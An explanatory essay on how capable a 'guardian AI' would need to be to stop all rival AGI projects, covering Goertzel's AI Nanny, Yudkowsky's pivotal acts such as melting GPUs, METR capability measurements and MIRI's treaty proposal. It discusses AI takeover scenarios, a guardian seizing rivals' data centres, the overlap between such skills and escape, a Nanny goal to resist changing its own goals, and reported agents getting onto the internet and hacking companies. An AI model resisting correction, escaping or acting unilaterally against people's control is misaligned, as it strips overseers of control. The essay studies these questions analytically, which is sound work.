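# How capable must a guardian AI be to stop every rival AGI project?

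## What a guardian AI would have to do

A guardian AI is an artificial intelligence whose task is to prevent anyone else from building dangerous advanced AI. Nobody has built one. The proposal comes from the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches capable people at most intellectual work. An AGI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. One careful developer does not remove that danger, because a less careful one can build an AGI a year later. A guardian would therefore have to deal with every rival project, meaning any other company, state or small group that could build an AGI.

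In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that nobody can practicably halt technology. As it advances, he argued, smaller groups can do more damage with less money and intelligence, while people become less able to monitor what goes on. He also argued that a system that merely holds things steady should be far easier to build than one that reliably brings about a good future. He thought a very long freeze on technology would be undesirable, so his guardian was to cede control within 200 years. Anyone who thinks governments could halt AI by treaty will reject his first premise and see little need for a guardian.

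Goertzel called his system an AI Nanny. The physicist Max Tegmark described a "Gatekeeper", which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised as a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) that interferes as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another one. More recent writers prefer "night-watchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from violence and theft. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), by an alignment researcher, uses the word for a peacekeeping artificial superintelligence (ASI). *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes putting one aboard every probe that leaves the solar system. These proposals assume different levels of capability. Goertzel wanted a "mildly superhuman"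 system, whereas the Gatekeeper and the night-watchmen are superintelligences.

### Pivotal acts

Much of the argument about how capable a guardian must be depends on the meaning of the term "pivotal act". People mostly use it to mean a deliberate action, usually done with an AI, that ends the danger of others building a catastrophic AGI. The term comes from Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Arbital's entry, *Pivotal act*, defines it more broadly to cover actions that make a "large positive difference a billion years later". According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the entry dates from 2015, and the term spread after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a series of conversations in 2021.

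Until November of that year, the entry called any event that saved or ruined the world pivotal, including an AI seizing the universe. An editor then limited the word to good outcomes, with the agreement of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The entry now called ruinous events "existential catastrophes" and used "astronomically significant events" for both kinds. The correction matters for estimates of minimum capability because wrecking the world looks much easier than securing it. Under the old definition, the weakest AI capable of a pivotal act might have been one that could only do harm.

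Arbital deliberately keeps the term narrow. It excludes curing cancer and building a theorem-proving machine that speeds up mathematics, because neither changes the race to AGI. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, the superintelligences. Dealing 1% more slowly changes nothing important, but a joker that keeps every ace in the deck for good would change the game, and a guardian would be that joker. Arbital's examples include preventing all hostile superintelligences, even temporarily, as well as drastically enhancing human intelligence.

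The entry also poses the design problem behind the question of minimum capability, which is to find a pivotal act such that an AI that can do it, and not much else, would be much safer to build. Google Maps is passively safe, meaning that it is harmless through lack of ability, whatever its goals, but it can't help with a pivotal act. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI could perform while still being too weak to be dangerous, even if it is misaligned. Whether any such act exists is sharply disputed.

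### Four parts of the job

A guardian AI would have to find every rival AGI project, stop it, keep it stopped for years, and withstand the reactions of states and of the rivals' own AIs.

The guardian would have to find every rival project, which requires surveillance. If there were a hundred projects and it had a 99% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others, its chance of detecting them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Goertzel wanted his system connected to powerful surveillance worldwide, online and in the physical world, and Forethought expects that its watchmen would have to monitor large industrial facilities and audit the use of computing power. According to the 2025 night-watchman essay, it is easy to detect one country invading another and a little trickier to detect bioterrorism. A frontier training run today is more like the invasion, since it needs an enormous,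 power-hungry data centre. If Goertzel is right that destructive technology comes within reach of ever smaller groups, and if that holds for AI, later projects will be harder to detect, as bioterrorism is.

Stopping a project could mean issuing a warning or a legal order, sabotaging its software or destroying its hardware. Under the night-watchman proposal, the system would either block a training run that might produce a competitor or audit the competitor to make sure it won't do anything the watchman would prevent. If a state invaded another, the system would warn the invader and, if the invasion continued, destroy the invader's weapons without injuring anyone. The system would need an overwhelming physical advantage to do that, but hardly any to issue a legal order.

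Keeping projects stopped is hard because knowledge survives the loss of equipment. If someone destroyed every advanced chip factory on Earth, their owners could rebuild within a generation, and in the meantime better algorithms might make it possible to run an AGI on old processors. Whether such a delay would be enough depends on what people do with it. Someone who expects a catastrophe within six months to two years could regard ten extra years as decisive, since that is five to twenty times as long as they expected to have for work on alignment. Someone who thinks alignment needs several decades would want the guardian to keep stopping rivals for that whole time, even as those rivals learn from each failed attempt.

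Opposition to a guardian may well begin before it works. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which rival states respond to any aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A guardian controlled by one state would look like such a bid to the others. At home, the authorities might arrest the developers and confiscate the system. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues more broadly that the side effects of being an institution willing to carry out a pivotal act could outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it from happening. Under the night-watchman proposal, the major powers would agree on the system's duties in advance and verify its training, to try to remove any reason for them to attack it. A rival close behind the guardian would also have its own AIs,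 which it could use to hide its work, defend its servers or attack the guardian's.

### Three meanings of "minimum"

People who disagree about the minimum capability of a guardian are sometimes answering different questions. One question is how much ability a guardian needs in absolute terms, regardless of how capable anyone else is. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* reflects this reading. A task-directed AGI carries out orders of limited scope, so its makers could in principle limit its power to what those orders require, if they solve the safety problems involved. This is appealing because each increase in ability they can avoid is one less thing that could go wrong.

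The required capability can also be read as a margin, the gap in capability between the guardian and its strongest rival. Expressed as the time the rival needs to reach the guardian's present capability, the margin is a lead. On this reading the required level keeps moving, so an AI that could police this year's projects may be unable to police next year's. In the night-watchman proposal, the watchman therefore improves itself continually, which also lets it raise the ceiling on what others may safely build. Forethought would have each watchman maintain a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The absolute and margin readings conflict in practice. If the makers cap a guardian's power for safety, it loses its margin once a rival passes the cap, so it has to make sure that no rival ever does.

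How capable the guardian must be depends on the authority and resources it already has. In the night-watchman proposal, the powers that build the system might supply it with forces at the start. If they refuse, it would have to fall back on diplomacy. At one extreme is "1984", one of Tegmark's scenarios as Conn lists them, in which a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and no AI enforces the ban, so the minimum capability of a guardian is zero. At the other extreme, an AI built by a company acting in secret would have to obtain through its own ability what a treaty could have granted, including access to other people's data centres. A claim like "a mildly superhuman AI would be enough" therefore means little unless it specifies who is behind the AI.

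### Measures of superhuman ability

"Superhuman" covers an enormous range of ability. A mildly superhuman AI is somewhat better than the best individual people, but large human organisations could still match it. A strongly superhuman AI could do things that all of present humanity could not do in the time available. Writers don't always use the words this way. Goertzel described his system as "somewhat above the human level", by which he meant perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes".

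An AI system can exceed people in quality of thought, in speed, or in the number of copies that run at once. One of Arbital's examples shows the effect of speed alone. An AI copies the minds of fifty human researchers into a computer and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. In one day each researcher lives through about 27 years, and the group does nearly 1,400 researcher-years of work, although none of them is cleverer than before. Copies help most with finding rivals, because ten thousand inspectors of modest ability can watch ten thousand sites. Neither speed nor numbers will shorten a physical experiment or make a parliament decide sooner.

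In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) rates AI systems by how much human effort they can outperform. A t-AGI outperforms most human experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has time t for the task. A one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short passage, a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers or negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup. To describe abilities beyond any individual's, Ngo adds a number of people: a (t, n)-AGI outperforms any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

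This notation suits a guardian because its opponents are organisations. A guardian would have to be something like a (2 years, 3,000)-AGI to outthink a laboratory of 3,000 people that has two years to hide and finish its project. This crude estimate is too high if the guardian can call on inspectors and police, and too low if the laboratory has strong AIs of its own. Ngo also leaves out how many copies run and for how long. He suspects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. Whether he is right matters a great deal for a guardian, because it must watch everywhere at once.

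A commenter on Ngo's post objected that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in kind. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new type of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought language models would never be able to do the research. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, though he expected the dates to be closer together than people would otherwise suppose.

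The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they capture something like Ngo's t for software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The trend in horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,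 recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that a guardian will have "ten times the horizon" of its rivals therefore needs to specify the rivals' horizon.

A single score can also hide uneven abilities. In METR's tests of November 2026, models did poorly on some tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the pattern to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success and works best where a computer can check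 success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. A guardian AI would need both kinds of ability. Breaking into a rival's server is easy to check because the attack either works or fails, but predicting how a nuclear-armed government will respond takes judgement, and the AI could not practise on the real thing. An AI could be far better than any human hacker but worse than a competent diplomat, and its average score would not show that it was unfit for the job.

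### Where frontier systems stand

By late November 2026 the strongest public models were too capable for METR's older test suite to measure reliably. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, and METR regards the suite's readings above 16 hours as unreliable. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America reported that it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially; on the older tasks, horizons had doubled about every four months. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts overstate what the models can do. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and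 where OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. On the other hand, public models may be weaker than the best unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation, published on 5 November, which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and that the company was using stronger models it had not released. All of these horizons compare an AI with one person at a time, so they measure Ngo's t but not n, the size of the organisation that a guardian could outdo.

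## The case that only a dangerously capable AI could do it

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that no weak pivotal act exists. On his view any AI able to stop every rival project could also kill everyone, so its makers could never count on its weakness to keep people safe. He made the argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons why AGI would be lethal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On AGI Ruin*, went through the list point by point and agreed with most of it, though he doubted some of the steps that matter here. Points 4 to 9 and point 11 bear on guardians, and together they make an argument with five premises:

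1. Once one group can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, other groups will be able to do the same within months to about two years.
2. One of them will destroy the world unless something stops them all.
3. People cannot stop them now by their own efforts, because the other groups would resist and are about as able as anyone who might try.
4. Stopping them therefore takes an AI that can do things people could not work out how to do.
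5. No AI with that much ability is passively safe.

If all five hold, a guardian must be dangerously capable, and only its alignment can protect people from it. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it. He says a weaker system would be useless because another company would still destroy the world six months later.

He counts an AI as dangerous if it can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. He also counts it as dangerous if it can treat people as machinery to manipulate and has any channel for influencing them.

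A guardian AI would also be hard to train. Developers teach an AI a skill by letting it fail where mistakes do little harm, often millions of times, and correcting it. They can't let a system fail a thousand times at disabling the world's AI hardware, because people would notice. The system would have to learn on small, safe tasks and then succeed at an enormous one it had never attempted, and its good behaviour would have to carry over as well.

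Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think present techniques can achieve even that, though he considers it possible in principle. He guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### Melting every GPU

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn or melt all GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. He imagines an AGI designing nanomachines that spread through the open air, find the chips and destroy them. He calls this a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to keep someone else from destroying the world. He explains that it has to be an overestimate because, if melting GPUs were the least demanding act that works, he could no longer say that he doesn't advocate it.

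He doesn't advocate it, for two reasons. The nanomachines would have to operate all over the Earth without hurting people or wrecking vital infrastructure, which would make the system needlessly hard to align. He also expects any workable pivotal act to shock the public, so he chose one that he can disown when someone objects. He uses it mainly to test alignment proposals, by asking how a given method would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many methods only work on systems too weak to do this.

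"Mild" describes the power required, not the difficulty of alignment. Elsewhere he wrote that open-air nanomachines would be a much bigger alignment problem than the least difficult pivotal act he could see, but he did not say what that act was. The GPU example sets an upper limit on the capability needed, since an AI that could melt every GPU would be powerful enough. To conclude that a guardian must be dangerous, he needs a lower limit, which he asserts with the word "mild" but does not derive. Someone could agree that melting GPUs would suffice and still think that something far easier would too. That is roughly the position of thezvi, who is less convinced that every pivotal act is about as hard as burning all GPUs. He also thinks readers who dislike the nanotechnology can ignore it, since a sufficiently intelligent system on the internet would find some other way to win.

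By Yudkowsky's standard, melting the GPU farms would keep rivals stopped only if the nanomachines also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would then stay suspended until someone chose to unlock it, whereas a single strike would cause only a "brief spasmodic costly delay". Arbital's standard also allows temporary prevention. The choice of standard affects how capable the AI must be, because it needs superiority only at one moment for a single strike but must maintain it for as long as an indefinite ban lasts.

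One critic doubted that even the nanomachines would meet the strict standard, because ordinary processors (CPUs) can do much of the work that GPUs do. The critic recalled a paper from about five years earlier in which Intel researchers, who were presumably biased, made a farm of CPUs competitive with the GPUs of the time. Chip designers could also study how the nanomachines distinguish a forbidden GPU from a permitted CPU, then design an AI chip that passes as permitted. To enforce the ban despite such tricks, the nanomachines might have to destroy many more chips, which would do more damage to an economy that runs on computers.

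Yudkowsky agreed that further moves might be necessary, but replied that anyone able to melt the world's GPUs could also make those moves. The reply is fair, but it means the guardian must be more capable. It would have to notice and counter each new trick, for years, against some of the best engineers alive, and a fixed program that destroys one kind of chip could not do that. Another critic argued similarly that if the rule were to destroy anything that performs more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, the swarm would need to know what a computer is and what to do about thousands of small machines working together. The critic couldn't see why building that would be much easier than solving alignment.

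### How soon rivals would follow

Yudkowsky expects rivals to follow quickly because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He predicted that five more groups would catch up within two years of the first. After that, he expects weaker and weaker groups, with a shrinking share of the world's computing power, to become able to build an AGI. If the strongest developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

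thezvi finds this the least convincing of Yudkowsky's claims. AGI might depend on a hard insight that only one group has, or the leader might simply be much more competent than the group in sixth place. People have failed for years to make useful discoveries, and have ignored some even when the discoverer tried to tell everyone. He suspects Yudkowsky is assuming that thieves will steal the leader's code, and doubts they would know how to use it. He still grants that there would be some deadline.

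Newer estimates tend to support Yudkowsky. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal published in 2026 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, estimates that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper also cites research showing that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. These figures describe how fast others reach today's frontier. They are less useful for predicting how fast others could catch a group whose AIs already do its research, because that group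 might pull away. For the present, a gap of months to two years is a reasonable guess.

An alternative to stopping every one of these groups is to let them proceed while building defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some AI-assisted weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually works, attackers may have their AIs before the targets are protected. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Nobody can test this argument against a particular case, because it concerns many unknown technologies at once. It still shows that relying on defence is risky, though not that defence must fail.

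### Lack of ability or lack of will

The third premise, that people can't stop rival projects by themselves, attracts the most criticism. One critic proposed launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. The weapons exist, and anyone of average intelligence could think of the plan, so by this argument a pivotal act needs no AI.

A defender of Yudkowsky's view argued that the plan wouldn't work, and that if humans could carry out a workable plan, someone would have thought of it and people would already be doing it. The critic objected that this reasoning would rule out all innovation, since every new thing is something nobody has done yet. The defender replied that innovation accumulates and has no deadline, while a pivotal act has to succeed with today's knowledge before AGI arrives. The critic then asked whether an American president who launched every warhead and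 caused a nuclear winter would also fail to prevent superhuman AI.

The premise that "if people could, they would have" infers inability from inaction, which works only when the people able to act also want to. Bombing the factories is a fairly good test of this premise, though as a plan it is monstrous and would only buy time. Nobody bombs them because nobody who commands the missiles wants to. The people who command the missiles are much less worried about AGI than the people who fear it most, who have no missiles.

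The dispute also depends on who counts as "people". Yudkowsky wrote that the opponents are on roughly the same level as you. That is true of one AI company facing others, since it can't raid their data centres or arrest their staff, but not of the United States and China acting together against a company. Scher and colleagues, who work for the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, believe that a halt led by those two countries would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments put it in place today. They write that the political will is missing. On their account, people already have the ability, provided that "people" includes superpowers.

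Yudkowsky's side can answer that even if governments could stop every rival AGI project by choosing to, that doesn't help if nobody knows how to persuade the necessary governments in time. One critic thought Yudkowsky's camp had given up on persuasion too early. The critic suggested that the obvious pivotal acts might be boring ones, like talking to the leaders of the top laboratories, and that there should be hundreds of requests and bargains to try before anyone concludes that nanobots are needed. Someone replied that the benefits of AI are large, that competitors in China and elsewhere would also have to agree, that they would benefit from cheating and be hard to catch, and that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. Someone else added that a ban might eventually have to cover anyone with a gaming graphics card and access to published research.

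Yudkowsky dismissed a version of the idea that a weak AI could supply the missing will. He wrote that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments would be "cool", but that another company would still destroy the world six months later. A much more persuasive AI might succeed, but an AI that can move governments against their inclinations is close to one that treats people as machinery to manipulate, which is on his list of dangerous abilities. A more limited AI could help inspectors or inform officials while people do the persuading. His argument allows for such an AI but implies that its help wouldn't be enough. Whether it would be depends on how close governments already are to acting.

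Political will is also a problem for the strong pivotal act. Someone asked Yudkowsky whether the team that melted the GPUs would have a government behind it to protect it from arrest. He said he couldn't see how anyone would get into that position in the current world, even with alignment solved. He didn't expect the owners of the big laboratories or their governments to knowingly go along. The least implausible routes he could picture were a secret team under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, or an emergency pact between Hassabis and Singapore. Another participant doubted that a small state could keep such a system if larger states wanted it. Yudkowsky considers this problem less hopeless than alignment but doesn't know how to solve it, and he counts keeping things stable afterwards as part of the act. A dangerously capable guardian would therefore need either the political support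 that a treaty lacks or enough power to act without it.

### What the failure to name a weak act proves

Yudkowsky supports his conclusion by saying that people have looked for a weak pivotal act, but nobody in his community has successfully named one. He requires that the act stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that people be unable to do it without the AI. He thinks nobody has found such an act because none exists.

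The failure to find a workable act is weak evidence that none exists if the search would probably have missed one, and thezvi gives reasons to think it would have. Anyone who found one might keep quiet for very good reasons, and he says he wouldn't publish such an idea himself. The searchers also tend to think alike, so they probably share blind spots, and a hundred failed attempts may be little stronger evidence than a few.

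For example, suppose someone begins with even odds that a weak pivotal act exists. If they think the public search had an 80% chance of finding an existing one, its failure should lower their estimate to about 17%. If they think the chance was only 20%, their estimate should fall to about 44%. Yudkowsky does not name the least difficult act he can see, which makes the 20% figure more believable because it shows that people in this debate withhold ideas.

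Another argument, which doesn't rely on the search, is that an AI weak enough to be safe without being aligned can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. Any weak pivotal act would therefore be something people could do without the AI. But this treats ability as a single quantity. Ten thousand copies of a harmless system could read more shipping records in a week than any committed group could in a decade, even if no copy were clever. The argument also assumes that an act within human reach would be no use, but the case of the chip factories suggests that people may not carry out such an act because they lack the will. Mowshowitz makes the related point that human thinking is not exactly safe either, so people might do the dangerous part of the thinking themselves and leave the rest to an AI.

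### Nanobots that destroy only dangerous AGIs

In one online discussion, someone who kept hearing that no weak pivotal acts exist suggested nanobots that destroy only dangerous AGIs as a possible counterexample. The questioner thought other laboratories might even like them, because developers could build whatever they wanted, and if they made a dangerous AGI by accident, the nanobots would destroy it before it killed anyone.

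The answer depended on the meaning of "weak", which describes the AI that performs the act. Even an act with gentle effects is not weak if it needs an aligned AGI and would end in catastrophe if that AGI were misaligned. The questioner had taken "weak" to mean politically mild, and accepted this.

Other replies were about how difficult this would be. One participant said that making a self-replicating species that reliably recognises dangerous AGI would be an incredible feat, and that a mutation that got past its error correction could make it eat other things. The species would have to compete with existing life for energy, which the participant thought was much harder than building AGI. It might also break treaties and start wars. The participant guessed that making it would take at least six months after AGI arrives. If Yudkowsky is right about rivals, some of them may have an AGI too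 by then.

The proposal also shows how restraint can raise the capability a guardian needs. A machine that melts every GPU has to recognise chips, but one that destroys only dangerous AGIs has to tell them from safe ones, from the outside, while they may be trying to look safe. Alignment researchers can't do that with the systems in their own laboratories. Sparing more of the world requires finer judgements, so the politically acceptable versions of the job may need more ability than the crude ones.

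### Whether dangerous abilities come separately

If the other premises are right, a guardian needs some ability beyond the human level. It could still be passively safe if it had that ability but no dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thinks abilities don't separate like this. He argues that the algorithms training finds most easily are ones that generalise, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones.

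Researchers have debated this using the example of nanotechnology. One expected that an AI able to design working nanotechnology would already be far better than people at hacking. He or she thought it would understand attacks like Rowhammer, which corrupts data by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip, and could model its operators and form deep strategies about them. Another replied that this assumes an AI learns all these things at the same time. This researcher suggested that developers could perhaps build an AI that was superhuman at nanotechnology but no better than people at anything else dangerous, and that this might be enough for a pivotal act. The same question arises for AIs that would only prove theorems or do alignment research.

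Recent events support Yudkowsky on closely related abilities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking the first anniversary of the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res) wrote under the same title, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model by March 2026, and that OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet and, in July, hacked other companies. If "stumbled upon" is accurate, skill at programming brought skill at breaking into computers without anyone intending it. METR's findings on judgement suggest that skill at diplomacy need not follow.

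One participant in the debate argued that a guardian must be able to disrupt rival laboratories' plans, even by taking full control of their data centres. Its makers run a similar laboratory, so they should expect it to be able to disrupt their plans too. The two cases aren't identical, because the makers control the building and the power switch and can inspect the system before releasing it. A guardian that worked through inspectors and court orders wouldn't need to break into anything. But a guardian that had to defeat unwilling rivals in secret would need largely the same skills as it would to escape.

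### What the holders of this view now recommend

Yudkowsky and MIRI do not recommend building a guardian. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, in an ostensible April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. The forum writer robo (2024) complained in *robo's Shortform* that the AI safety community had tried to stop people from building dangerous AIs by researching how to build AIs, while looking down on the ordinary method of asking governments to make them illegal.

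MIRI has since turned to that method and to the public. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing the book in 2025, described MIRI's bet that people are tired of hedged messages and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case plainly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states plainly that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* reports an interview published in October 2026 in which Soares put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%. He called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and to favour specialised uses such as cancer research.

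MIRI's objection to building a guardian no longer depends on there being rival projects. MIRI (2025) considered a world in which one project under tight international controls does all frontier AI development and every other project is banned. This is about the most favourable setting for building a guardian, since the builders would face no race and have governments' support. MIRI concluded that by far the most likely outcome is still that everyone dies. Without competition, the builders would have more time, but MIRI thinks nobody knows how to align what they would be building.

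Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose instead that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them.

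The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms. The proposal's writers regret this but consider it unavoidable, because limits on chips alone would fail as algorithms improve. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough to check on. If a country openly defied the ban, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate. The halt might last decades. It could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, and perhaps once the world had a single, globally monitored project that proceeded with due caution.

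Others who want to slow AI doubt that a treaty is possible. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told the interviewer Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an AI disaster with a large death toll to push the American and Chinese leaders into a direct deal. He also said the technology to confidently verify Chinese compliance doesn't exist today. Scher and colleagues would rely on on-site inspectors until better methods arrive, so they and Harris disagree about whether countries are able to enforce a ban as well as whether they are willing to. If Harris is right, even superpowers can't yet stop every rival project.

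Political will grew in the autumn of 2026, though from a low base, and none of the resulting proposals binds any developer yet. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced American legislation with the same aim. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

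An international halt is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2022 argument. He wrote that restraint only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide, and the proposed agreement is meant to stop both. It would make the third premise false for a coalition of governments, without using any AI, as in Tegmark's "1984" scenario. The claim that an AI strong enough to stop every rival would be dangerous still applies to any company or state that hopes to act without such a coalition.

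The opportunity for a halt may not last. Scher and colleagues say that their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that new capabilities or methods could undermine it. Once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to police how people run existing models as well as control training. If algorithms keep improving at the current rate, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them.

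## The case that a mildly superhuman AI is enough

Goertzel presented his AI Nanny as an alternative to Yudkowsky's proposal of the time, a dramatically superhuman AI whose goals would stay friendly to people even as it rewrote itself. Goertzel objected that nobody had any idea how to build such an AI. He expected human-level AI to come from moderate breakthroughs and ordinary engineering, and he thought a system somewhat above that level could hold off the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines start to change the world faster than people can follow. The delay could last until people understood the Singularity better.

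### The parts of the AI Nanny

Besides its intelligence and its surveillance network, the Nanny would control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and other buildings. Its software would contain an explicit set of goals, and it would take whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel listed seven goals:

- resist changing its own goals
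- resist changing its general intelligence rapidly
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance
- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misinterpreted its goals

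The Nanny is a guardian only because one of its goals is to protect itself from threatening technologies. Some of its other goals require abilities that a guardian doesn't need. Ending involuntary death, for example, would take a great deal of original medical research, whereas stopping an AI project might take only a raid on a data centre. A system that only stopped rival projects could therefore be weaker than the Nanny.

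Goertzel returned to the idea twice in 2012. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) asked only for "at least human level intelligence", but the system would still have great power to watch and police the world. It would let science advance fairly freely but forcibly prevent anything that seemed to be leading to highly advanced AGI too early. It would have no inclination to reproduce itself, so people would have to decide how many copies to run. In his journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel kept the phrase "mildly superhuman" but considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever as well as one that would only delay it. A permanent Nanny would have a harder job because it would have to cope with every technology that people ever invent.

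### Who supplies the power

If a suspicious project appeared, the Nanny would have to recognise the danger and decide what to do, using evidence from the surveillance network and force from the robots. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared Goertzel's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader remarked that anyone who already had all this infrastructure would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good. The remark supports Goertzel's claim that a mild system could be enough, but the claim assumes that the infrastructure already exists. Yudkowsky was asking how a group without those powers could stop everyone else.

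Goertzel partly conceded that the Nanny would require a world government. Either some party would install it without permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do now. He thought both were conceivable, and he expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw how serious the risks were. Goertzel and Pitt saw bringing the Nanny to power ethically as a significant practical obstacle, and they did not say how to do it.

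Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, thought a world government was unlikely to arise peacefully under present conditions. It might arise if one country first gained an overwhelming military advantage, or if a disaster persuaded most states to give up their sovereignty to the United Nations. Such a disaster could be a computer virus that used AI to wreck infrastructure worldwide. Most countries could then join peacefully, and the coalition would force the rest to comply.

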